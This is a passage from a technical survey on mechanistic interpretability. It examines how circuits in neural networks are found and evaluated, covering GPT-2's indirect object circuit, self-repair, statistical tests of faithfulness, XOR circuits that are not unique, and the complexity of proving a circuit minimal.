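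Overlap also depends on what you count as the same part. The figure of 17 out of 18 ignores layers, so two circuits agree on a relation even if they use it at different depths. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits from transformers that they trained to predict proof steps. The overlap between two models' circuits was high for the ten top-scoring attention heads, but much lower when Sheng and Fu broke ties between heads at random. It was also low for groups of connections, sometimes close to chance. Darade and Thorat don't report the overlap between their circuits' layer-edges.

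They varied the search thresholds by combining three values for the first drop (1, 2 and 5 points) with three for the later drops (10%, 20% and 30% of the first). They tested every combination on each model, for 27 checks in total. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 92.77% with the 17 shared relations, and 21 of the 27 contained all of them, so the result doesn't depend on the exact value of 2 points.

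The checks are less independent than they appear, though. Three use the original settings, which contain the shared relations by definition, so only 24 checks are new, and 18 of those succeeded. The threshold for later drops mainly affects how many layers of a relation survive, which the overlap measure ignores. Lowering the first threshold will mostly add relations to those already found. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) warns about this kind of nesting, because if looser settings always keep everything that stricter ones keep, the parts common to all settings are just those of the strictest. Parekh also notes that surviving a set of thresholds shows robustness only within that set.

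A more direct way to look for an alternative is to delete the first circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this check for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. In all four models tested, the second search recovered almost none of the behaviour. The check would miss an alternative that shares an essential edge with the first circuit. In the digit models, every good circuit must include the relation from the D digit to the first output position, so deleting the whole first circuit would guarantee that the second search fails. A search for alternatives in these models should keep that relation and penalise reuse of the first circuit's other relations.

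### Does the model combine N, B and D late?

The formula for the answer suggests finding B^D, dividing N by it, rounding down, and taking the remainder. To look for these quantities, Darade and Thorat fitted linear probes, regressions that predict a quantity from the residual stream. At the position of the D digit, the probes predicted B^D perfectly (R² = 1.00) and N/B^D almost as well (R² = 0.96). These results suggest, but do not show, that the model computes N/B^D there and passes it on.

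The paper concludes instead that the model carries N, B and D mostly separately and combines them late in the text, at the output positions, but not necessarily late in the network. The most important layer for reading the D digit is layer 1, the second of ten. How the output positions then compute the answer remains unknown.

In the circuit, the digits of N, the last digit of B and the D digit all feed the output positions directly, and no relation carries the digits of N into the positions for B or D. The D position therefore can't contain N/B^D when only the circuit is on, yet the model still answers 93.40% of prompts. This shows that combining N, B and D at the output positions is enough for most prompts, whatever other circuits exist.

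The sparse circuit doesn't show that the intact model combines everything late. Another sufficient circuit might send the digits of N to the last digit of B, combine the two there, and pass the result to the output. The search could miss this pathway if the direct routes from N compensated whenever the search masked one of the pathway's links.

The patching experiments don't depend on the choice of circuit, because they use the full model. They pair each test prompt that the model answered correctly with three donor prompts that have different answers. One donor differs only in N, one only in B and one only in D. At every layer, the experiments replace the keys and values that the output positions receive from the D digit with the donor's. These vectors determine how strongly a position attends to another and what it reads there. Everything else comes from the original prompt.

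When the donor differed in D, the model gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. When the donor differed in N or B, the model always kept its original answer. A five-layer model gave almost identical results. If the output positions relied on N/B^D from the D position, a donor with a different N should often have changed the answer. No alternative circuit can contradict these measurements, but redundancy limits what they show. The output also receives N and B directly, so the copies at the D position could be backups that have no effect while the direct routes work.

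The order of the prompt strengthens this evidence. N and B come before D, and only the output comes after it, so the D digit's position is the only place where the model could combine all three before the output. The patching tests this position, so the case against an early combination of all three doesn't depend on the circuit.

The evidence on whether N and B combine with each other before the output comes from the circuit and its threshold checks. The only link between the two fields in those checks runs from the letter "N" to the letter "B", and it appears in 3 of the 27. It can't carry the value of N, because the letter "N" comes before N's digits in the prompt and can't attend to them. A direct test would patch the positions for B with donors that differ only in N. If the answer changed, the model would be combining N and B before the output, and the circuit would be missing that step.

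All these tests use prompts in the order N, B, D, although training included all six orders. In a prompt that begins with D, later positions could combine D with N or B before the output.

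## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2: testing for more than sufficiency

Darade and Thorat tested only whether their circuit was sufficient. Four years earlier, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had also tested whether GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification was complete and minimal. Researchers still use versions of their criteria. But their "minimal" does not mean subset-minimal, and a circuit can pass their test even if half of it would be sufficient on its own.

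### Twenty-six heads in seven groups

As in the earlier example, the model has to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues built such sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

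You could solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does roughly this. They worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct paths from that head to a chosen target. They first looked for the heads that directly affect the logits, then for the heads that affect those, and so on. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads:

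| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the word after the subject's first mention, which name came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the subject's second mention to its first, and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from the subject |
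| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

The MLP blocks are not candidates and stay on, as in the digit study. They do matter, since ablating all of them after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

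For the kept-only test, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. They measured faithfulness by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) and F(C) are the average logit differences of the full model and the circuit. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference.

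The explanation also predicts something that a kept-only test can't check. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, it should make more mistakes when the indirect object is repeated too. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the subject from 0.7% to 23.4%. Mentioning the subject again instead lowered it to 0.4%. This is good evidence for the duplicate-detection step, but it doesn't identify the heads responsible.

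### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues did not expect to find the backup name movers. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They added the eight of these heads with the largest effects to the circuit, using a cut-off of 2% that they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. The others attend equally to both names or mainly to the subject. The negative name movers also changed, and one of them began to push towards the right answer.

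The name movers contribute most to the answer in the intact model, but removing them does so little damage that this measure alone would make them seem unimportant. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the answer's score by itself. Its total effect is how much the score changes when you ablate it and let later components respond. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. This is called self-repair, and in this example it makes the total effect less than half of the direct effect.

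Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. For the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's logit but now lowered it less.

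Rushing and Nanda extended the finding of self-repair to single heads and ordinary text in several families of models. The repair was usually partial, but it varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. They traced perhaps 30% of it to normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output pointed in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. They doubted that any single mechanism could explain self-repair.

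Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one can. On their account, a component that seems to step in was already opposing the ablated one, and now has less to oppose. They varied the signal λ from an upstream component between 1, its normal value, and −1, its value on an input with the opposite answer. The contribution of a downstream component r followed a straight line:

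E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Suppose own_r is 0.1 and γ_r is −0.5. In the intact model, the component contributes 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. With the signal at the neutral value of 0, it contributes 0.1. In an ablation experiment, this increase of 0.5 would count as "repair", although the component follows the same rule in both cases.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values left out of the fit. In GPT-2's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, though those cases involved different models and tasks from Rushing and Nanda's.

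The account may not cover everything that happens when a head is missing. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The heads that suppress copying lost almost all their effect, as we would expect if removing a head releases the opposition to it, while the response of the backup heads grew. But when the experimenters cut only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads, the backup heads did not take over, so they must be responding to more than the loss of that direct input.

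Backup heads are a practical problem for circuit discovery because they are almost invisible in an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two scores for picking out the eight documented backup heads from the 141 heads that are not name movers. A score based on the effect of ablating each head in the intact model ranks a backup head above a non-backup head 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A score based on how much that effect grows once the name movers are removed does so 94% of the time. The 94% figure is high partly because Wang and colleagues chose these eight heads for their effects after the same removal. The 60% figure is more informative, because it implies that a search that removes one head at a time would miss most of the backup heads.

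### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be faithful without including any backup heads. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that computes the OR of two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, much like the earlier network with two copies of its input. Either circuit alone is faithful, but they want an explanation to include both because the model uses both.

Their completeness criterion therefore removes the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, and compares what is left. For every K within C, the gap

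|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. In the OR example, take C₁ as the circuit and remove all of it. Nothing remains of the circuit, but the model still works through C₂, so the gap is large and C₁ is incomplete.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit is not complete by their own standard. The sets found by the greedy search mix heads from several groups, and nobody has a clear interpretation of them.

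The minimality criterion is meant to exclude irrelevant heads. For each head v, it requires some set K of other heads in the circuit for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. In other words, you first remove K, then remove v as well, and see whether v made a difference in that setting. The choice of K matters most for the backup heads. With the three name movers removed, the circuit's logit difference was 2.11. Removing one backup head then lowered it to 1.88, a second to 1.65 and a third to 1.49.

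Every head passed, with scores from about 1% to 37% of the model's logit difference, but a small change is enough to pass. One backup head passed because removing it after the other heads in its set K lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The criterion also counts changes in either direction, so one of the three name movers passed even though removing it after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

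A head passes if it matters in at least one setting, so the test can't show that the circuit needs it. In the OR example, C₁ and C₂ together count as minimal because, when K is C₂, removing any part of C₁ destroys the behaviour. But either half is sufficient alone, so the combination is not subset-minimal. The two criteria aim to include every part the model can use, which is reasonable but different from finding the smallest circuit that works.

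As a baseline for their 26-head circuit, Wang and colleagues tested a simpler one with 13 of those heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. The simpler circuit therefore reproduces the model's average logit difference better on the kept-only test, so the full circuit can't be subset-minimal at any threshold it meets. The simpler circuit did worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but the two did about equally badly under the greedy search.

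He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 Small and found that the smallest successful one has three heads. For each pair of sentences, they replaced the chosen heads' outputs at the last word of one sentence with those from the other, the donor, and counted a success if the model then preferred the donor's answer. A subset passed if it succeeded on more than 90% of 2,048 pairs. The rest of the model stayed on, and the donor run had already computed which name to copy. Three heads are therefore enough to carry the answer at the end of the sentence, but the test doesn't show that they can find it on their own.

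The meaning of "complete" has also shifted. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a circuit is complete if ablating it has about the same effect as ablating the whole model. This is Wang and colleagues' criterion applied only to the case where K is the entire circuit. It replaces 67 million comparisons with one complement test, which would still expose a duplicate like C₂ but would miss gaps that appear only when part of the circuit is removed, such as those the greedy search found. Other researchers still apply all three original criteria. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies them to a circuit of 189 heads, which outperforms the intact model when everything else is ablated, and acknowledges that its account departs from a sparse circuit on minimality.

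### A circuit that passes all three tests and contains a smaller one that also does

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels uit de Bos and Iván Arcuschin show that useless parts can satisfy the formulas. Their example is a network that adds the outputs of three nodes. Node A always computes the right answer, and the other two always output −1 and +1. Any node left out of a circuit has its output set to zero (zero ablation), and the circuit scores 1 if its sum is right and 0 otherwise.

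| Circuit | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, −1, +1} | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {A} | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {A, +1} | 0 | No | No | Yes |

The full network counts as minimal because removing any one node makes the sum wrong. But the two constants cancel, like the +5 and −5 edges earlier, so you can remove both without changing the sum. This objection is stronger than the one from the OR example, because a second working pathway arguably belongs in a full inventory of what the model can use, while two constants that cancel do not. To fix this, uit de Bos and Arcuschin favour testing the removal of every subset of nodes, not just every single node.

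The circuit {A, +1} has the opposite problem, because it is incomplete but becomes complete when you remove the +1. This happens because K can be the empty set, so an unfaithful circuit automatically counts as incomplete. The criterion also doesn't test the effect of adding a component, which is the obvious way to find out whether something is missing. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes a search that starts from Wang and colleagues' heads and tries adding others singly, in pairs and in groups of up to 16. The search is part of a study of whether circuits explain a model's errors as well as its successes.

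Whether a network counts as minimal can also depend on how you draw its graph. If you merge the −1 and +1 nodes into one, the merged node always outputs 0, so removing it changes nothing. The network is then no longer minimal, even though it computes the same sum.

Circuits in real models often contain smaller sufficient ones too. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) presents a way of training models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. For the indirect object task, seven of the resulting circuits were small enough for every subset to be checked, and five of these seven contained a smaller faithful subset. Typically, 15% of the edges in the circuits from the further-trained models mattered individually, compared with 0% in circuits from the unmodified models.

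### Which published circuits pass statistical tests

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness gap without a standard for how large a gap is acceptable. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three tests that end in a pass or a fail:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
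- **Independence:** after you ablate the circuit, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should change its score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed an edge from each.

They applied these to six circuits. Two come from transformers that the program Tracr compiled from known algorithms, so their true circuits are known. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences in a two-layer model, and the docstring circuit predicts argument names in Python documentation in a four-layer model. The last two are from GPT-2 Small, where one predicts indirect objects and the other chooses a later year.

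| Test | Compiled (both) | Induction | Docstring | Indirect object | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Fail |

The paper reports conflicting results on whether the docstring circuit is minimal. Its main results list the circuit as passing the minimality test, but its appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as passing and reports that fewer than half of the docstring edges can be distinguished from irrelevant ones.

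The indirect object circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, the best result among the four circuits from trained models but well short of 40%. The test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often it would miss one.

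To see how much of each circuit was superfluous, they removed its edges cumulatively, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the indirect object circuit and 50% of the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness, so both contain smaller circuits that are about as faithful. For the indirect object circuit, faithfulness rose and fell as they removed more edges, probably because of components such as the negative name movers. Since they tried only one order of removal, removing a different set of edges might shrink this circuit by much more than 20%.

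The circuits are still far from arbitrary. The indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and ablating it did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. But ablating it did more damage than ablating the entire model when the ablation used values from a counterfactual prompt, and this did not happen when it used zeros.

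### One circuit, scores from below 0% to above 100%

Miller and colleagues re-evaluated the indirect object circuit and found that the kept-only score is just as sensitive to details that researchers often treat as minor. Wang and colleagues had obtained 87% by replacing the outputs of whole nodes with average values and treating each token position separately.

| Change to the evaluation | Effect on the score |
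|---|---|
| Ablate the edges outside the circuit instead of the nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use values from a single counterfactual prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more counterfactual sentences | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the subject is named first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt and then average | Substantially higher |

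Some combinations gave scores below 0% and others above 100%. The circuit hypothesis is about particular edges at particular positions, so the most fitting test ablates edges at specific positions. The median score on that test was well over 100%, so the circuit exceeds the full model by that measure.

The order of averaging affects the result. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The averages are 2.5 and 2, so the circuit recovers 80% of the model's average. If we instead calculate a percentage for each prompt, we get 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The real circuit also matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages for the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

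There may be no single correct evaluation, because whether a circuit needs an edge can depend on the type of ablation. In one model compiled with Tracr, an edge carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which removes the position information, but not under ablation with values from another input, which supplies the same information. Earlier work had scored three discovery methods against the version with the edge, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the version that matched their own ablation, all three recovered it perfectly.

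These choices also matter in models other than GPT-2. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selects circuits using counterfactual values. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of its 64-edge docstring circuit in Gemma-3-1B and its 512-edge one in Llama-3.2-3B falls to 0, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still reaches 92%. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) supports the finding about word order with new GPT-2 circuits, each containing 5% of the edges. A circuit found on prompts that name the indirect object first scored −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 on prompts that name the subject first. Circuits found on three other sets of prompts also scored higher on the subject-first prompts.

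Some researchers now repeat their experiments with a second type of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, uses zero ablation first and then mean ablation. Others have gone much further with the indirect object task, running 15,840 analyses of it or searching for alternative circuits that share few edges.

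## XOR in a tiny network: every circuit enumerated

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search completely, because nobody can test every candidate circuit in GPT-2. They trained multi-layer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of simple units, on Boolean functions such as XOR. They split an explanation into where in the network the computation happens and what algorithm it follows, and found that neither was unique in their main example.

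### Eighty-five circuits without an error

The network takes two bits, passes them through two hidden layers of three units each, and outputs their XOR. It has 2×3 + 3×3 + 3×1 = 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible subsets of connections, although many leave no path from input to output. Méloux and colleagues ran each candidate circuit without the other connections and checked whether it still behaved like the full network. They found 85 that did so perfectly.

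This number is a lower bound because the search used a sparsity cut-off of 0.3, which excluded the densest circuits. If sparsity is the share of connections removed, a circuit could keep at most 12 of the 18 connections. The cut-off then excludes only about 5% of the possible sets of connections, but these include the full network and are the most likely to pass.

The 85 perfect circuits may not be 85 separate mechanisms, because a perfect circuit often stays perfect when you add a connection that doesn't affect the answer. If seven such connections were harmless in any combination, one subset-minimal circuit would produce 128 perfect ones. The count alone therefore can't rule out a single small circuit plus versions of it with harmless connections added. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the same experiments as showing that many incompatible circuits remain after selecting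 for minimality as well as faithfulness, so harmless connections don't fully explain the count.

The task also makes perfect scores easier to get. Two bits allow only four inputs, and with a one-bit answer to each, a circuit can behave in only 2⁴ = 16 ways. Many of the quarter of a million sets of connections must therefore behave alike. A circuit in a language model has to match a much richer behaviour, which is less likely to happen by chance, but there are also vastly more candidate circuits.

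### Several algorithms read into one circuit

Méloux and colleagues use "where-then-what" to describe finding a circuit first and then interpreting it. They interpreted each circuit they found by looking for ways to read it as a set of logic gates. In a valid reading, each unit's activation stands for a 0 or a 1, and each unit's bit follows from the bits of the units that feed it. The circuits had 535.8 valid readings on average, for a total of about 45,500 circuit-reading pairs.

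This ambiguity arises partly because activations are continuous, so someone has to decide which values count as 0 and which count as 1. Suppose the first hidden layer has two units, h = x₁ + 2x₂ and g = 2x₁ + x₂. The second layer computes p = h + g and q = ReLU(h + g − 3), and the output is (p − 2q)/3.

| x₁, x₂ | h | g | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
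| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Unit q is positive only when both inputs are 1, so we can read it as AND. We then have to read unit p as OR, because otherwise p and q would carry the same bit and couldn't determine the output. The output is then "OR but not AND", which is XOR.

The first layer is less clear. If every positive value of h counts as 1, h is OR. If only values of 2 or more count, h is a copy of x₂, and if only 3 counts, h is AND. In the same way, g can be OR, a copy of x₁, or AND. Of the nine combinations, three carry enough information to determine p and q:

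- h is OR and g is AND, and the second layer copies them.
- h is AND and g is OR, and the second layer copies them the other way round.
- h is x₂ and g is x₁, and the second layer computes OR and AND from them.

All three readings fit the table perfectly, but they differ on which unit computes OR, and even on whether the first layer computes anything. You can also swap the labels 0 and 1 for any of the four hidden units, which gives 3 × 2⁴ = 48 formally valid readings. A large count can therefore include many readings that differ only in their labels, so 535.8 readings need not mean hundreds of different strategies.

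Some networks are much less ambiguous. Hadad and colleagues write XOR as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). One hidden unit is 1 only for "x₁ without x₂", the other is 1 only for "x₂ without x₁", and each is 0 otherwise. Since each unit takes only two values, there is only one way to separate them, and so only one reading apart from swapped labels.

### Starting from the algorithm

The opposite strategy, "what-then-where", starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for parts of the network that match its variables. To test a match, the researcher uses an interchange intervention, which patches a unit's value from one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

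This test separates the three readings of the example network. Each of h and g can take its value from any of the four inputs, which gives 16 combinations. If outputs above 0.5 count as 1, the reading in which h and g copy the inputs predicts 14 of the 16 correctly, and the other two predict 11 each. The interventions favour the copying reading, but they also show that no reading in terms of logic gates is exact. The network does arithmetic, adding the inputs and subtracting a correction when both are 1. A search restricted to logic gates could never return that answer.

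In the trained XOR network, many explanations passed even this stricter test. Méloux and colleagues found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy for two candidate algorithms. They report that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it.

If one algorithm fits several locations, a researcher knows what the network computes but not which units to edit. If several algorithms fit one location, she may be able to switch the behaviour off there without knowing what the units do, and the algorithms may imply different results for an intervention she hasn't tried.

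### Wider networks, more tasks and random weights

A network with two inputs, one output and two hidden layers of k units has k² + 3k connections. Going from two units per layer to five raises the number of connections from 10 to 40, and the number of subsets of them from 1,024 to about a trillion. Méloux and colleagues found that non-uniqueness persisted in larger networks, and also when they changed the length of training, trained on noisy inputs, or trained a network on several tasks at once.

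Training on several tasks could reduce the number of rival circuits, because it should leave a small network with less spare capacity. Adding noise to the inputs could also reduce the number, because circuits that agree on the four exact inputs can disagree on values near them. Neither change guarantees that only one circuit will remain.

The more recent *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also uses small perceptrons trained on Boolean tasks, and tries to identify the conditions that produce equivalent circuits. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, while methods that encourage sparsity, such as penalising the size of the weights, were only weakly correlated with uniqueness. The result for width fits an argument in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that the number of candidate circuits grows so fast with width and depth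 that some are bound to produce nearly the same output.

Task complexity was a strong predictor, though in an unexpected way. As tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but the number of redundant circuits rose. This would make sense if many of the circuits are padded versions of each other. In pre-trained language models, the model's confidence also seems to matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

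Exhaustive searches also find many incompatible explanations in networks with random weights. These explanations aren't necessarily false, because a random network computes some function of its inputs, and a circuit can reproduce that function exactly. But a perfect circuit that can be read neatly as logic gates is not evidence that training produced a mechanism. Conmy and colleagues' experiments on reset networks, described earlier, raised a similar concern about learned masks.

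Méloux and colleagues also searched part of a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Images vary far more than pairs of bits, so the XOR result is not just due to having only four inputs. They searched only part of the classifier because trying every circuit soon takes too much computation. As with the 85 XOR circuits, we can't tell from the total how many are subset-minimal.

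### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Researchers often write as if they had found the only explanation. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. One common pattern was calling the result of a patching experiment "the" circuit. Whether this is a serious mistake depends on what the explanation is for.

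A realist wants to know the algorithm that the network actually runs. The weights are fixed and every activation can be measured, so there is a fact about what happens inside, and some accounts of it are wrong. In the example network, three readings fit all four inputs, but interventions exposed errors in each, while the arithmetic description was exact. A wrong account can also fail later, because explanations that agree on every tested input may differ on new ones.

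*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows this view but argues that a realist needs evidence that singles out one algorithm before claiming to have found it. Access to every weight is not enough, because an explanation has to simplify and the weights don't determine which simplification to use.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) goes further and questions whether a network has "One True Decomposition" at all. In biology, one scientist may treat a neuron's firing as a basic event, while another explains it by the opening of ion channels. Both describe mechanisms, and which description is more useful depends on the purpose. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

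This is a good defence of explanations at several levels, but it doesn't help much with rival explanations at the same level. A neuron can fire and its channels can open at the same time. But the claims "h computes OR and g computes AND" and "h computes AND and g computes OR" make conflicting predictions about some interventions, so at least one is wrong.

A pragmatist wants explanations that let people predict and control the network, and Méloux and colleagues accept that such explanations may not need to be unique. If two explanations lead to the same predictions and successful interventions, choosing between them makes no practical difference. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view that Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025. In that version, researchers measure progress by success on proxy tasks, which they choose so that success would help with some ultimate goal.

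Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. In the earlier network with two copies of its input, one copy is enough to predict the output, but someone who wants to switch the behaviour off has to know about both.

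A pragmatist could answer that such failures call for better proxies rather than a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues partly agree, arguing that different tasks need different degrees of identification. Editing one piece of knowledge requires more than sorting inputs into two classes. This suggests requiring only that the explanations that survive testing agree on the question at hand. Even that can be hard to achieve. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers explanations filed with a regulator, where a different but equally defensible analysis could change the official statement.

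Others hope to rule out more explanations by requiring each one to meet several criteria at once, since different tests expose different faults. The blog post *comparing across possible worlds* tries this on a small XOR network. Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and for necessity. Two further scores measured whether the rest of the network could restore the answer without the circuit, and whether the answer survived when the rest of the network was corrupted. One set of units did best on both of these further scores.

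But that set of units allowed several choices of connections, which all scored the same on all four criteria. Preferring simplicity doesn't always help either, as the symmetry of the two-copy network showed. Méloux and colleagues also consider that some of this ambiguity may be permanent, as in sciences where several valid theories coexist.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models share an interpretation, without having to name the right algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour. They then check whether a model's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score near 1 means this comparison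 doesn't distinguish the two models.

The first test used transformers built to recognise whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They implemented six hand-written algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count its elements. Models with the same algorithm had high scores. The average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect object task, where earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits, the averages were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two.

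The method can therefore detect a difference between algorithms without describing either one, but it still depends on a choice of circuit. For the indirect object task, Sun and Toneva made their variants by intervening on components outside the circuits that earlier studies had found. Starting from another sufficient circuit would change which components they could intervene on, and could produce different scores.

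## Proving a circuit minimal: computational cost and verified guarantees

Méloux and colleagues could search their XOR network exhaustively because it had only 18 edges. A graph with n edges has 2ⁿ subsets, so every extra edge doubles the number of candidate circuits.

A proof that a k-edge circuit is subset-minimal must rule out the circuit's 2ᵏ − 1 proper subsets, while a proof that it is the smallest circuit must rule out every set of fewer than k edges anywhere in the graph. For the 68-edge circuit in GPT-2 Small, that means about 3 × 10²⁰ sets for the first claim and about 10²⁰⁷ for the second. A proof therefore needs an argument that eliminates many sets at once.

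### Which searches are hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth. For multi-layer perceptrons, they classified many questions about circuits by how quickly the time to answer them grows with network size.

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm.

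Finding a sufficient circuit with at most u units is NP-hard, even if the circuit only has to match the network on one input. Finding the smallest circuit is at least as hard, because comparing its size with u shows whether a circuit with at most u units exists. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, even checking a proposed circuit is difficult, since a single mismatch disqualifies it. Questions of this form ("is there a circuit such that, for every input, …?") belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and probably harder problems.

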